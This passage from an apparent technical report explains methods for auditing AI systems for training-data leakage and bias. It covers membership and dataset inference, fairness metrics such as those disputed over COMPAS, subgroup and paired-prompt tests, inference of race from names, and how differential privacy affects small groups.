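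The method can audit differential privacy without another training run. Suppose the auditor hides each real string among c candidates. If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, the chance that the real string ranks first is at most

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

With no leakage (ε = 0), the chance of ranking the real string first among c candidates is 1/c, the same as guessing. More candidates allow the auditor to prove larger leaks. Rossi and colleagues used 197 strings from GitHub. If a model ranked every real string first, the auditor could prove an ε of at least about 4.2 at 95% confidence with two candidates per string, and about 7.6 with 32. In their experiments, longer lists gave better bounds when ε was large, but shorter lists worked better when it was small, because picking the right string from a long list is harder when the signal is weak.

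No large pretrained language model with differential privacy was openly available, so the team demonstrated the audit on four small models, of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, that it had fine-tuned on the strings. The audit needed no retraining, but nobody has yet applied it to a large model that came with a privacy guarantee.

The other use of natural identifiers is dataset inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection. The auditor takes 100 real strings from the collection, generates 127 alternatives to each, and ranks each real string among its alternatives using a combination of several membership scores. If the model was not trained on the collection, the ranks should be spread evenly from 1 to 128. A statistical test then gives the p-value, which is the probability of getting ranks at least as uneven as those observed if the model was not trained on the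 collection.

Rossi and colleagues tested three Pythia models and one OLMo model, whose training data is public. They ran 31 tests on collections that the models had trained on, and every p-value was 0.0031 or lower. In seven tests on collections that the models had not trained on, the lowest p-value was 0.066. With a threshold of 0.01, all 38 results were correct. Seven tests on unused data are too few to measure a low rate of false accusations, so confidence that the rate is low has to come from the design of the test.

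The method must combine many strings because one string provides very little evidence. On the largest Pythia model, the best single score identified strings from the training data with an average AUROC of only 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The method therefore works on a collection of texts, but cannot determine whether the model trained on one person's letter.

It also has several practical limits:

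- The auditor needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which many commercial services do not provide.
- The generated strings must match the real ones exactly in form. When the researchers generated strings with the wrong mix of capital and small letters, the test accused models that had never seen the data.
- A high p-value is inconclusive. It may mean that the model did not train on the collection, or that the trace is too weak to detect.
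- A collection of private letters may contain few random strings. For a set of school mathematics problems, the team used versions with different numbers instead, and this worked on a small model that they had fine-tuned on 100 of the problems.

A hash may also appear on several websites. If it does, a strong result shows that the string was in the training data, but not which site it came from. How well a model memorizes random characters is only indirect evidence of how well it memorizes a name and a diagnosis.

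### Controlling false accusations

An auditor who tests many documents will wrongly flag some as training data by chance. If a publisher tests 1,000 articles that a model has never seen and flags every one with a p-value below 0.05, it should expect about 50 false positives. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) aims to control such errors.

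Their method splits each document into chunks and combines the chunks' membership scores in a way that gives great weight to a few strong signals, since a model may have memorised only one passage of a long paper. It then compares the document's score with the scores of n calibration documents, which are similar texts known to be absent from the training data:

p = (1 + number of calibration documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

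If two of 99 calibration documents score at least as high as the suspect, p = 3/100 = 0.03. The calculation assumes only that a suspect document not used in training is interchangeable with the calibration documents, so that each is equally likely to have the highest score. It can therefore be done without a theory of how the model behaves.

Niu and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995, to decide which documents to name. The auditor sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, chooses q, the acceptable average share of false accusations among the named documents, and finds the last position r at which the p-value is at most r × q / m. The auditor then names every document up to that position. With ten documents and q = 0.10, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.10. If the three lowest p-values are 0.002, 0.015 and 0.028 and the rest are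 above 0.10, the auditor names the first three documents.

A separate test checks whether the collection as a whole differs from the calibration documents. The table shows the results when half the documents in a collection were in the training data.

| Documents | Model | Collections of 30 to 100 documents flagged | Training documents correctly named, with q = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pythia-6.9B, original training | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
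| Synthetic web text | Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned for ten passes | 96.7% to 100% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned for two passes | 100% | about 75% |

A publisher with 100 papers could thus establish that a model had probably trained on some of them, but could identify fewer than one in ten of the papers the model had used. Fine-tuning on medical conversations left much clearer traces. This result is more worrying for patients, because companies tend to use their own private records at the fine-tuning stage.

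The average share of false accusations stayed below 10% in all the main tests. It exceeded 10% in one variation, where few of the documents had been in the training data and the calibration set contained too many long medical answers. The guarantee fails in this way whenever the calibration documents differ from the suspect documents. Niu and colleagues prove that the error rate can rise by no more than the size of this mismatch, measured as the largest difference in probability between the real situation and an ideal one. An auditor usually cannot measure that difference.

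The framework also requires some documents whose membership the auditor already knows, and these are hard to get without the developer's help. Niu and colleagues suggest using text published after a model's release as the non-members, which risks reintroducing the old problem with dates. They warn that differences in time can affect the scores. Yet one of their four case studies, on copyrighted books, treats 105 classics published by 2021 as likely training data and 60 books from 2023 as unseen, so a high detection rate there could partly reflect the age of the books.

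## Checking for bias across many groups

A computer can calculate any common measure of bias in seconds from a list of decisions that includes each person's group and what later happened to them. Choosing which measure to use and which groups to compare is harder.

### Three measures of equal treatment

Suppose a court uses a tool that labels defendants as having a high or low risk of reoffending. It labels 100 people in group A, of whom 40 later reoffend, and 100 people in group B, of whom 20 do. In group A, 60 people get the high-risk label and 36 of them reoffend. In group B, 20 people get it and 12 of them reoffend.

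Let G stand for a person's group, Ŷ = 1 for a high-risk label and Y = 1 for someone who reoffends. Researchers mostly use three criteria:

- Demographic parity requires the tool to give the label to the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).
- Equal error rates, also called equalised odds, require the tool to be wrong equally often about people with the same outcome: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.
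- Calibration requires each label ŷ to mean the same thing in both groups: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, G = B).

These definitions follow *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The table applies them to the two groups.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
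|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk labels among everyone | 60/100 = 60% | 20/100 = 20% | No |
| High-risk labels among people who did not reoffend (false positives) | 24/60 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% | No |
| Low-risk labels among people who reoffended (false negatives) | 4/40 = 10% | 8/20 = 40% | No |
| Reoffenders among people labelled high risk | 36/60 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% | Yes |
| Reoffenders among people labelled low risk | 4/40 = 10% | 8/80 = 10% | Yes |

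The tool is perfectly calibrated, so a given label implies the same chance of reoffending whichever group the defendant belongs to. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in group B.

Demographic parity is the easiest criterion to check because checking it doesn't require a record of what happened later. The disparate impact ratio in ETSI's census example is a relaxed version of it. Loftus and colleagues object that meeting demographic parity can require a system to treat very similar people differently because of their group, which the law sometimes forbids.

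### Why both sides were right about COMPAS

The dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending tool from the first section, has the same structure. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica called the tool biased after comparing the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among people with no new offence on record, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among people who reoffended, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

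Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, measured what share of the people rated higher risk reoffended. In ProPublica's own figures, about 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with that rating did. By this measure, the scores meant roughly the same thing for both groups, and the small difference did not disadvantage Black defendants.

Neither side had made an arithmetical mistake. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right, FNR the false-negative rate and FPR the false-positive rate. In a group of N people, the tool correctly labels N × p × (1 − FNR) people as high risk. For each of those, it wrongly labels (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the wrong labels by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives

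FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. In Broward County, the recorded base rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe exactly unless it made the predictions perfect.

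Calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold unless the base rates are equal or the predictions contain no errors, a general theorem that Loftus and colleagues credit to Kleinberg and colleagues and to Chouldechova. Calibration and demographic parity also conflict when base rates differ. If the tool gives each label to the same share of both groups, and people with the same label reoffend at the same rate in both, the base rates must be equal. Demographic parity and equal error rates can hold together when base rates differ, but only if the labels are unrelated to who reoffends, which would make the tool useless.

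The theorem concerns exact equality. When base rates are similar, a tool can come close to meeting all the criteria, so auditors should check how large each gap is as well as whether one exists.

Vadlamani and colleagues describe researchers running an automatic fairness monitor on the COMPAS data. The results supported ProPublica's claim when the researchers specified the false-positive rate, and Northpointe's when they specified the share of high-risk labels that were wrong. Nothing in the data determines which metric a court should care about. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is jailing people who would not have reoffended has a reason to equalise false-positive rates across groups, while someone who worries that judges will misread the scores has a reason to insist on calibration. Auditors can at least name the metric before they see the result, so that nobody can choose the one that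 gives the answer they want.

All the COMPAS figures also depend on the accuracy of the official record. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group, that group's recorded base rate is too high. Loftus and colleagues point out that a tool can satisfy calibration or equal error rates and still reproduce this difference.

### Searching through combinations of attributes

The lender in the section on manual review approved half of women, half of men and half of each age group, but only 40% of older women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a desired result. A model trained to treat men and women equally, and young and old people equally, may shift the unfairness onto a combination of these groups that nobody checked.

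They measure unfairness to a subgroup by multiplying its share of the population by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. The older women are a quarter of the lender's applicants and their approval rate is 10 percentage points below the overall rate, so their score is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. A subgroup with 1% of the applicants and a gap of 30 points scores only 0.003. The weighting makes statistical sense because gaps in tiny groups are hard to measure, but it means a system can treat a small minority very badly and still pass.

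Ten yes/no attributes give 59,048 subgroups, which a computer can check one by one. Thirty attributes give about 206 trillion, which would take six and a half years to check at a million subgroups a second. Auditors therefore need a method that finds the worst subgroup without checking them all, but Kearns and colleagues proved that this is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple kinds of subgroup.

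The proof shows that the search is equivalent to a known problem in machine learning. Any subgroup with an unusual approval rate gives a rule that predicts the lender's decisions a little better than guessing. Finding such a rule when no rule predicts perfectly is called weak agnostic learning, and nobody knows a method that always does it quickly.

The equivalence also suggests a practical approach, because ordinary learning algorithms often find good rules even though they aren't guaranteed to. An auditor can train one to predict the system's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. If it succeeds, the rule it has learned describes a subgroup worth investigating. Kearns and colleagues did this with linear regression, a simple method, and report that it worked well on real datasets. If the algorithm finds nothing, it may still have missed a badly treated subgroup.

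### Fifty false alarms in a thousand tests

Testing many subgroups raises the same problem as the publisher's 1,000 articles in the previous section. If a system treats 1,000 subgroups fairly, testing each one at the 5% level will still produce about 50 false alarms. If the system treats 20 of the 1,000 worse, and the tests catch every one, the auditor will get 20 true alarms and about 49 false ones.

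The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A gap in a subgroup then counts as evidence of bias only if its p-value is below 0.00005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole audit to 5% or less. But the stricter threshold also makes real bias harder to detect. To keep the same 80% chance of finding a given gap, each subgroup would need about three times as many people.

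The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure from the previous section is less strict, but its standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways. Subgroups overlap heavily (one applicant may be a woman, a renter and over 60), so this assumption may not hold.

Goyal and colleagues cite a method designed for this situation, from *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024). It uses the bootstrap, which estimates the effect of chance by resampling the data. In outline, the software draws a new sample of people from the original records, in which some people may appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the gap for every subgroup and records the largest change from the original results. Repeating this many times gives a margin of error that covers all the subgroups at once with, say, 95% confidence. Each person drawn keeps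 all their attributes, so the method automatically accounts for the overlap between subgroups.

An auditor can use the same margins to clear a subgroup as well as flag one. If the auditor decides in advance that a gap of up to 5 points is acceptable, and a subgroup's gap is under 5 points even at the unfavourable end of its margin, the auditor can certify it. For many subgroups, the auditor will be able to do neither. In a subgroup of 32 people with a 50% approval rate, the margin is about 17 points in each direction before any allowance for multiple tests.

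Checking a system repeatedly creates the same difficulty. An auditor who tests a fair system with fresh data every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.95^12). Sequential tests keep that chance within a set limit, however often the auditor looks at the results. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg et al., 2023) presents such a test based on gambling.

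Suppose the auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and checks applicants in pairs, one from group A and one from group B. For each pair, the auditor bets a fifth of the money that the lender favours group A. If the lender approves only the applicant from group A, the money grows by 20%. If it approves only the applicant from group B, the money shrinks by 20%, and otherwise it stays the same. When the approval rates are equal, the bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore raise an alarm as soon as it reaches £20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the true approval rates were 60% for group A and 40% for group B, reaching £20 would typically take about 100 pairs. A smaller gap would take much longer to detect, and a full audit would also need bets that the lender favours group B.

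### Changing only the name

An auditor testing a language model can make up the applicants. In a paired-prompt test, the auditor sends the model two prompts that are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership, and compares the answers. Kusner and Loftus, in an article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint, suggest a similar experiment in which doctors would recommend treatments for two patients whose profiles differ only in the ethnic associations of their names.

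Pairing makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 CVs to a screening model twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The model shortlists 300 of them under the man's name and 280 under the woman's. If these were two separate sets of 1,000 CVs, the gap of two percentage points would be about one standard error, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. But because the CVs are the same, the auditor can set aside those that got the same decision both times. Suppose 40 CVs made the shortlist only with the man's name and 20 only with the woman's. If the name had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

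Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor should also submit some CVs twice, unchanged. If decisions on these CVs flip nearly as often as they do when the name changes, most of the flips seen with name changes are random.

The test cannot detect bias linked to anything that stays the same in both prompts. A model that marks down every CV with a five-year career break will treat both CVs in a pair identically, although more women than men take such breaks. Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of a person's identity are as easy to change as a name. Names may also suggest age or social class, so a difference in results between two names is not always due to ethnicity.

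Open-ended answers are harder to compare. If a chatbot advises two users on asking for a pay rise, the replies may differ in length, tone and the salary they suggest, and most of the differences will be harmless. Someone has to define which differences matter, and there are usually too many replies to judge without an AI model. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI judge to compare ChatGPT's replies to the same requests from users with different names. The judge found that fewer than 1% of the name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. It agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender but less often about race, so the result is less certain for race. Testing many features of the replies also again raises the risk of false alarms.

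### Choosing queries that narrow the answer

Auditors with black-box access often have to pay for each query or stay within a query limit. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing queries carefully reduces the number needed to measure bias. They used real comments and biographies because they consider hand-written templates a poor guide to how a system behaves in use.

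They measure bias as the difference in AUROC between two groups. For a hate-speech detector, AUROC reflects how reliably it scores toxic comments above harmless ones. An AUROC of 0.90 for comments about one group and 0.76 for comments about another gives a gap of 0.14. The measure suits systems that produce scores because it does not depend on where the user sets the cut-off.

The method works in rounds:

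1. The auditor queries the system on a small starting set of texts.
2. Software trains two small language models to reproduce the system's scores so far. It pushes one towards the largest gap between the groups that is compatible with those scores, and the other towards the smallest.
3. The two resulting gaps are the upper and lower limits of the estimate.
4. The auditor next queries the texts on which the two models disagree most, and repeats the process until the limits are close together.

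Hartmann and colleagues tried this on two systems, choosing from about 50,000 texts for each. One was a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased by reversing labels in its training data. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which they asked to infer people's occupations from short biographies of men and women. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error to fall below a chosen tolerance. Stratified sampling picks texts at random within each group.

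| System | Actual gap | Tolerance | Stratified sampling | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hate-speech detector | about 0.14 | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Biased hate-speech detector | about 0.14 | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

The largest saving, 41-fold, was for a severe bias that the researchers had planted, and the 5,956 figure is uncertain (95% interval 1,268 to 7,652). For GPT-4.1-mini, the saving was about fivefold at the strict tolerance and small at the loose one. The loose tolerance is also of little use for that model, because an error of 0.05 is larger than the gap the auditor is trying to measure. During the first 100 or so queries to GPT-4.1-mini, the method did worse than random sampling.

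The limits contained the true gap in more than 95% of cases for the hate-speech detector. They did so less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs greatly from the small models that imitate it. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the limits as a guarantee in such cases. The auditor also needs texts with known correct answers and known groups, and enough computing power to retrain the two models in every round. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with their aim of helping auditors who have few resources. The method therefore makes most sense where queries are scarce or expensive.

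Queries chosen for their usefulness are less typical, so the software keeps their mix of groups and labels close to that of the full collection. The full collection may also be unrepresentative. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that an audit can over- or underestimate a disparity if its queries do not resemble those of the people the system serves. It proposes that several auditors, each familiar with a different part of the population, run their own queries and share only the totals. This works for demographic parity because the measure depends only on counts, which the auditors can add together.

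### Hidden shortcuts in medical data

Auditors can also look for bias before anyone has trained a model. In medical data, a common cause of bias is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the diagnosis. Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University gave an example in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026). If a dataset combines images from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic, a model may learn to associate cancer with the cancer clinic's camera and the rulers its staff use to measure tumours. It may then fail on a photograph from someone's phone.

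Unberath's group and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed G-AUDIT, a tool to find such shortcuts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool scores each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, on two measures.

The first is utility, or how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis. If A is the attribute and Y is the diagnosis, utility is their mutual information,

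MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The tool also adjusts the score for chance. The second measure, detectability, is how well a model can work out the attribute from the image or text. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both, because a model can't exploit a feature that it can't see.

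A model might predict a patient's age correctly just because it has detected cancer, which is more common in older patients. To prevent this from inflating the detectability score, G-AUDIT trains separate models on the malignant and benign images. The table shows its results for ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
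| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The greatest risks came from the images' dates and original dimensions, which probably indicate the camera or clinic. The researchers had already resized every image to the same dimensions, so some trace of the original size must have remained. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed these risks.

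The utility scores are hard to interpret on their own, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much a shortcut of that strength could reduce a model's performance. They trained a model on images with an artificial mark that was as informative about the diagnosis as the real attributes were. When they tested the model on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis, its AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, and a model trained on the real data might not use the shortcut at all.

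The tool also worked on medical notes and intensive-care records. In two of three tasks involving stigmatising language in doctors' notes, the medical specialty was a more likely shortcut than the patient's race or sex. But the obstetrics patients were all female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relies on specialty could still produce different results by sex and race.

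G-AUDIT can only examine recorded attributes. It would detect Unberath's rulers if the dataset noted which images contained one, or perhaps indirectly through the name of the clinic. Some attributes are medically relevant, so a person with medical knowledge has to decide whether a high score indicates a fault. A low score does not rule out bias. Skin colour scored zero for utility, meaning it gave no information about the diagnosis in this dataset, but a model could still be less accurate on dark skin if its training data included few examples.

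### The health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of bias in medical AI involved a model that predicted its target well. US health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

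The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year as a stand-in for medical need, and did not use race. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to unequal access to care and reduced trust in doctors among the possible reasons.

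They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally healthy. This exchange raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) mistakenly attribute the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested a change of target separately, by training new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The last of these shares is nearly double the first but still well below 46.5%.

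Most of the checks described so far would have missed the problem. The cost records could have been complete and correct. A paired test that changed only the patient's race would have found no effect, because race was not an input. A calibration check against cost would have passed, because at the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and the figures were also close among patients with the highest scores.

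Demographic parity would have been misleading. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the records but 17.7% of the automatic selections, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the algorithm did not disadvantage Black patients, because the rule ignores how sick people are. Comparing error rates would not have helped if the auditor had counted an error as a wrong prediction of cost, and repeating that comparison across thousands of subgroups would have had the same flaw.

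Calibration against health did work. This check compares how sick Black and white patients with the same score are. It is easy to automate, but it requires data on diagnoses and test results, and someone has to suspect that cost and need are different. Doctors did not make up for the missing check. They could consider patients' records before enrolling them, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

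A later tool, AEquity, compares possible targets automatically. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a test on data from the same case. AEquity compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions using only 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, and the researchers report that this was enough to identify the least biased of the three. However, AEquity can only rank the targets it is given, and the researchers already knew from Obermeyer and colleagues that cost was the problem and which alternatives to try.

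Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed them in a dataset of 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the input data or the training method.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* now includes the question that would have exposed the fault: "Is the prediction target an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs?" Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to record who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why they thought it represented the real goal. Software cannot answer those questions, but an auditor who had the answers would have known to compare the scores with patients' health, using records the hospital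 already had.

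## Where the three checks conflict

A change that helps a system pass one check can make it fail another, or make another harder to run. A bank that deletes its customers' ethnic origin to protect their privacy can no longer tell whether it rejects one ethnic group more often than another. Training a model with differential privacy can make it less accurate for small groups, and a filter that removes bad text may also remove text written in a minority's dialect.

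### What EU law allows

EU data protection law treats ethnic origin, religion, health and a few other subjects as "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only on specific legal grounds. Sex and age are not on the list, so bias by sex or age is easier to test for. The EU's AI Act originally included such a ground for bias checks in Article 10(5), but only for providers (developers) of high-risk systems.

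The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deleted that paragraph and inserted a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Organisations that use high-risk systems can now rely on it too, as can providers and users of other AI systems and models. The conditions stayed the same, and an organisation must meet all six:

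- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
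- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

For the newly included organisations, the bias must also be likely to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a permits them to check for such bias but does not require it. According to the National Law Review, EU data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for a limit to what is strictly necessary. The final text applies that limit to everyone.

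Two of the conditions make a bias check harder to verify. If no other party may see the data, an outside auditor may have to write the test and trust the company to run it. Once the company has deleted the data, it cannot repeat the test on its next model without collecting the data again.

US lenders face a sharper conflict. Federal law forbids them to discriminate by race but generally bars them from recording an applicant's race, except for mortgages (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*).

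### Guessing race from names and addresses

US regulators and researchers often work around this by inferring race from surnames and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates the probability that a person with surname s in area g belongs to group r:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, P(g | r) is the share of the group that lives in the area, and the sum covers all groups. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and an area is home to 3 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its white residents. Someone with that surname in that area is then Black with probability (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%.

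The simplest audit then puts each person in their most likely group. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, show what this does to a gap between two groups in one area, if names have no effect on the outcome beyond their link with race:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Here, a is the share of people labelled white who are really Black, and b is the share of people labelled Black who are really white. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, with a = 10% and b = 30%. The approval rate is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68% for people labelled white and 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 70 = 56% for people labelled Black. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12 and the disparate impact ratio rises from 0.71 to 0.82, so a lender that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

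Errors in labelling people's race can also create an apparent gap where none exists. *NY Real Estate Racial Equity Analysis via Applied Machine Learning* (2025) cites a validation in which BISG labelled 41.8% of non-white people as white, and earlier work showing that BISG tends to mistake well-off minorities for white people and poor white people for minorities. For example, a lender might have 100 Black and 100 white applicants, half of each group rich and half poor, and approve 80% of the rich and 40% of the poor regardless of race. The approval rate would be 60% for both groups. If the software labelled ten of the rich Black applicants as white and ten of the poor white applicants as Black, the rates would appear to be 56% for Black applicants and 64% for white applicants.

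Xin, Hooker and Huang cite mortgage studies in which BISG overstated racial gaps, and a study of loan approvals in which inferred race understated them. Even software that infers race with high overall accuracy can produce these errors, because their size and direction depend on which people it mislabels.

Auditors can estimate the size of each group more accurately by keeping the probabilities, so that the person in the first example counts as 67% Black and 33% white. Chasalow and colleagues found that, among Florida voters who had stated their race, assigning each person to one group overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities cut these errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points. But this does not guarantee a better estimate of the gap between groups. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024)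 reports a proof that if Black applicants are less likely to get a loan than comparable white applicants, weighting by probability always understates the gap.

A newer method, BIRDiE, corrects for this, but it assumes that a name does not affect the outcome once race, place and other recorded facts are known. That assumption may be reasonable for a lender whose model does not use names as input, but it is doubtful for a hiring tool that processes whole CVs.

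Inference also raises a privacy problem, because it produces a guess about each person's race that the person never supplied. Chasalow and colleagues replace official name statistics with lists of typical names, which a language model can generate. Their method also worked for religious sects in Lebanon's voter registry. It could help auditors measure religious bias in countries without official name statistics, but anyone else could also use it to guess a person's religion.

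### Who pays for differential privacy

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) was the first paper to show that DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence and adds noise, can reduce accuracy most for small groups.

One experiment used a collection of handwritten digits, with about 6,000 images of each digit except 8, which was cut to 500. Without privacy protection, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With DP-SGD at an ε of about 6.2, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

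The model learns from batches of 256 images, and a typical batch contains only two or three 8s. The model is still bad at 8s, so each one produces a large change to its weights. Early in ordinary training, these changes measured about 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. DP-SGD with a limit of 1 would cut a change of 12 to a twelfth of its size, but a change of 3 only to a third. The noise then distorts the weak signal from a few 8s more than the combined signal from many 2s. Accuracy on 8s was 93% with either the limit or the noise alone, so most of the loss came from combining them.

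Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in more realistic tasks. A model that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images. A model that classified tweets by mood lost more accuracy on tweets in African American English.

Later studies found that group size is only part of the explanation. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one test in which accuracy fell by 68 points for the rare class and 7 points for the others. But on two other datasets, including the Adult census data that ETSI scored, the smaller group did not always lose more. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, cites larger losses for small groups in X-ray classification and in predicting patients' deaths. It also cites evidence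 that PATE, another private training method, affected groups more evenly than DP-SGD.

A 2023 study suggested that the problem mostly came from reusing training settings chosen for non-private models. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this on six datasets in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025). With reused settings, DP-SGD significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. Choosing new settings for the private model narrowed the gap on two of those four, but removed the whole effect of DP-SGD on only one. Trying many settings on private data also leaks some information, although Demelius and colleagues cite evidence that the leak is usually small in practice.

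The conflict also arises when releasing synthetic data instead of a model. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites work in which synthetic data made with differential privacy kept overall accuracy but often reduced fairness for minority groups. Giving up differential privacy could also hurt those groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite research showing that attacks exploiting leaked training data affect underrepresented groups most, so the people who lose the most accuracy may also need privacy most.

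### Filters that remove more than faults

Cleaning a table can raise its integrity score while making it less representative. Suppose a hospital has 900 records from one group of patients, 5% of them incomplete, and 100 from another, 40% of them incomplete. Deleting every incomplete record raises completeness to 100% but reduces the smaller group's share of the table from 10% to 6.6%.

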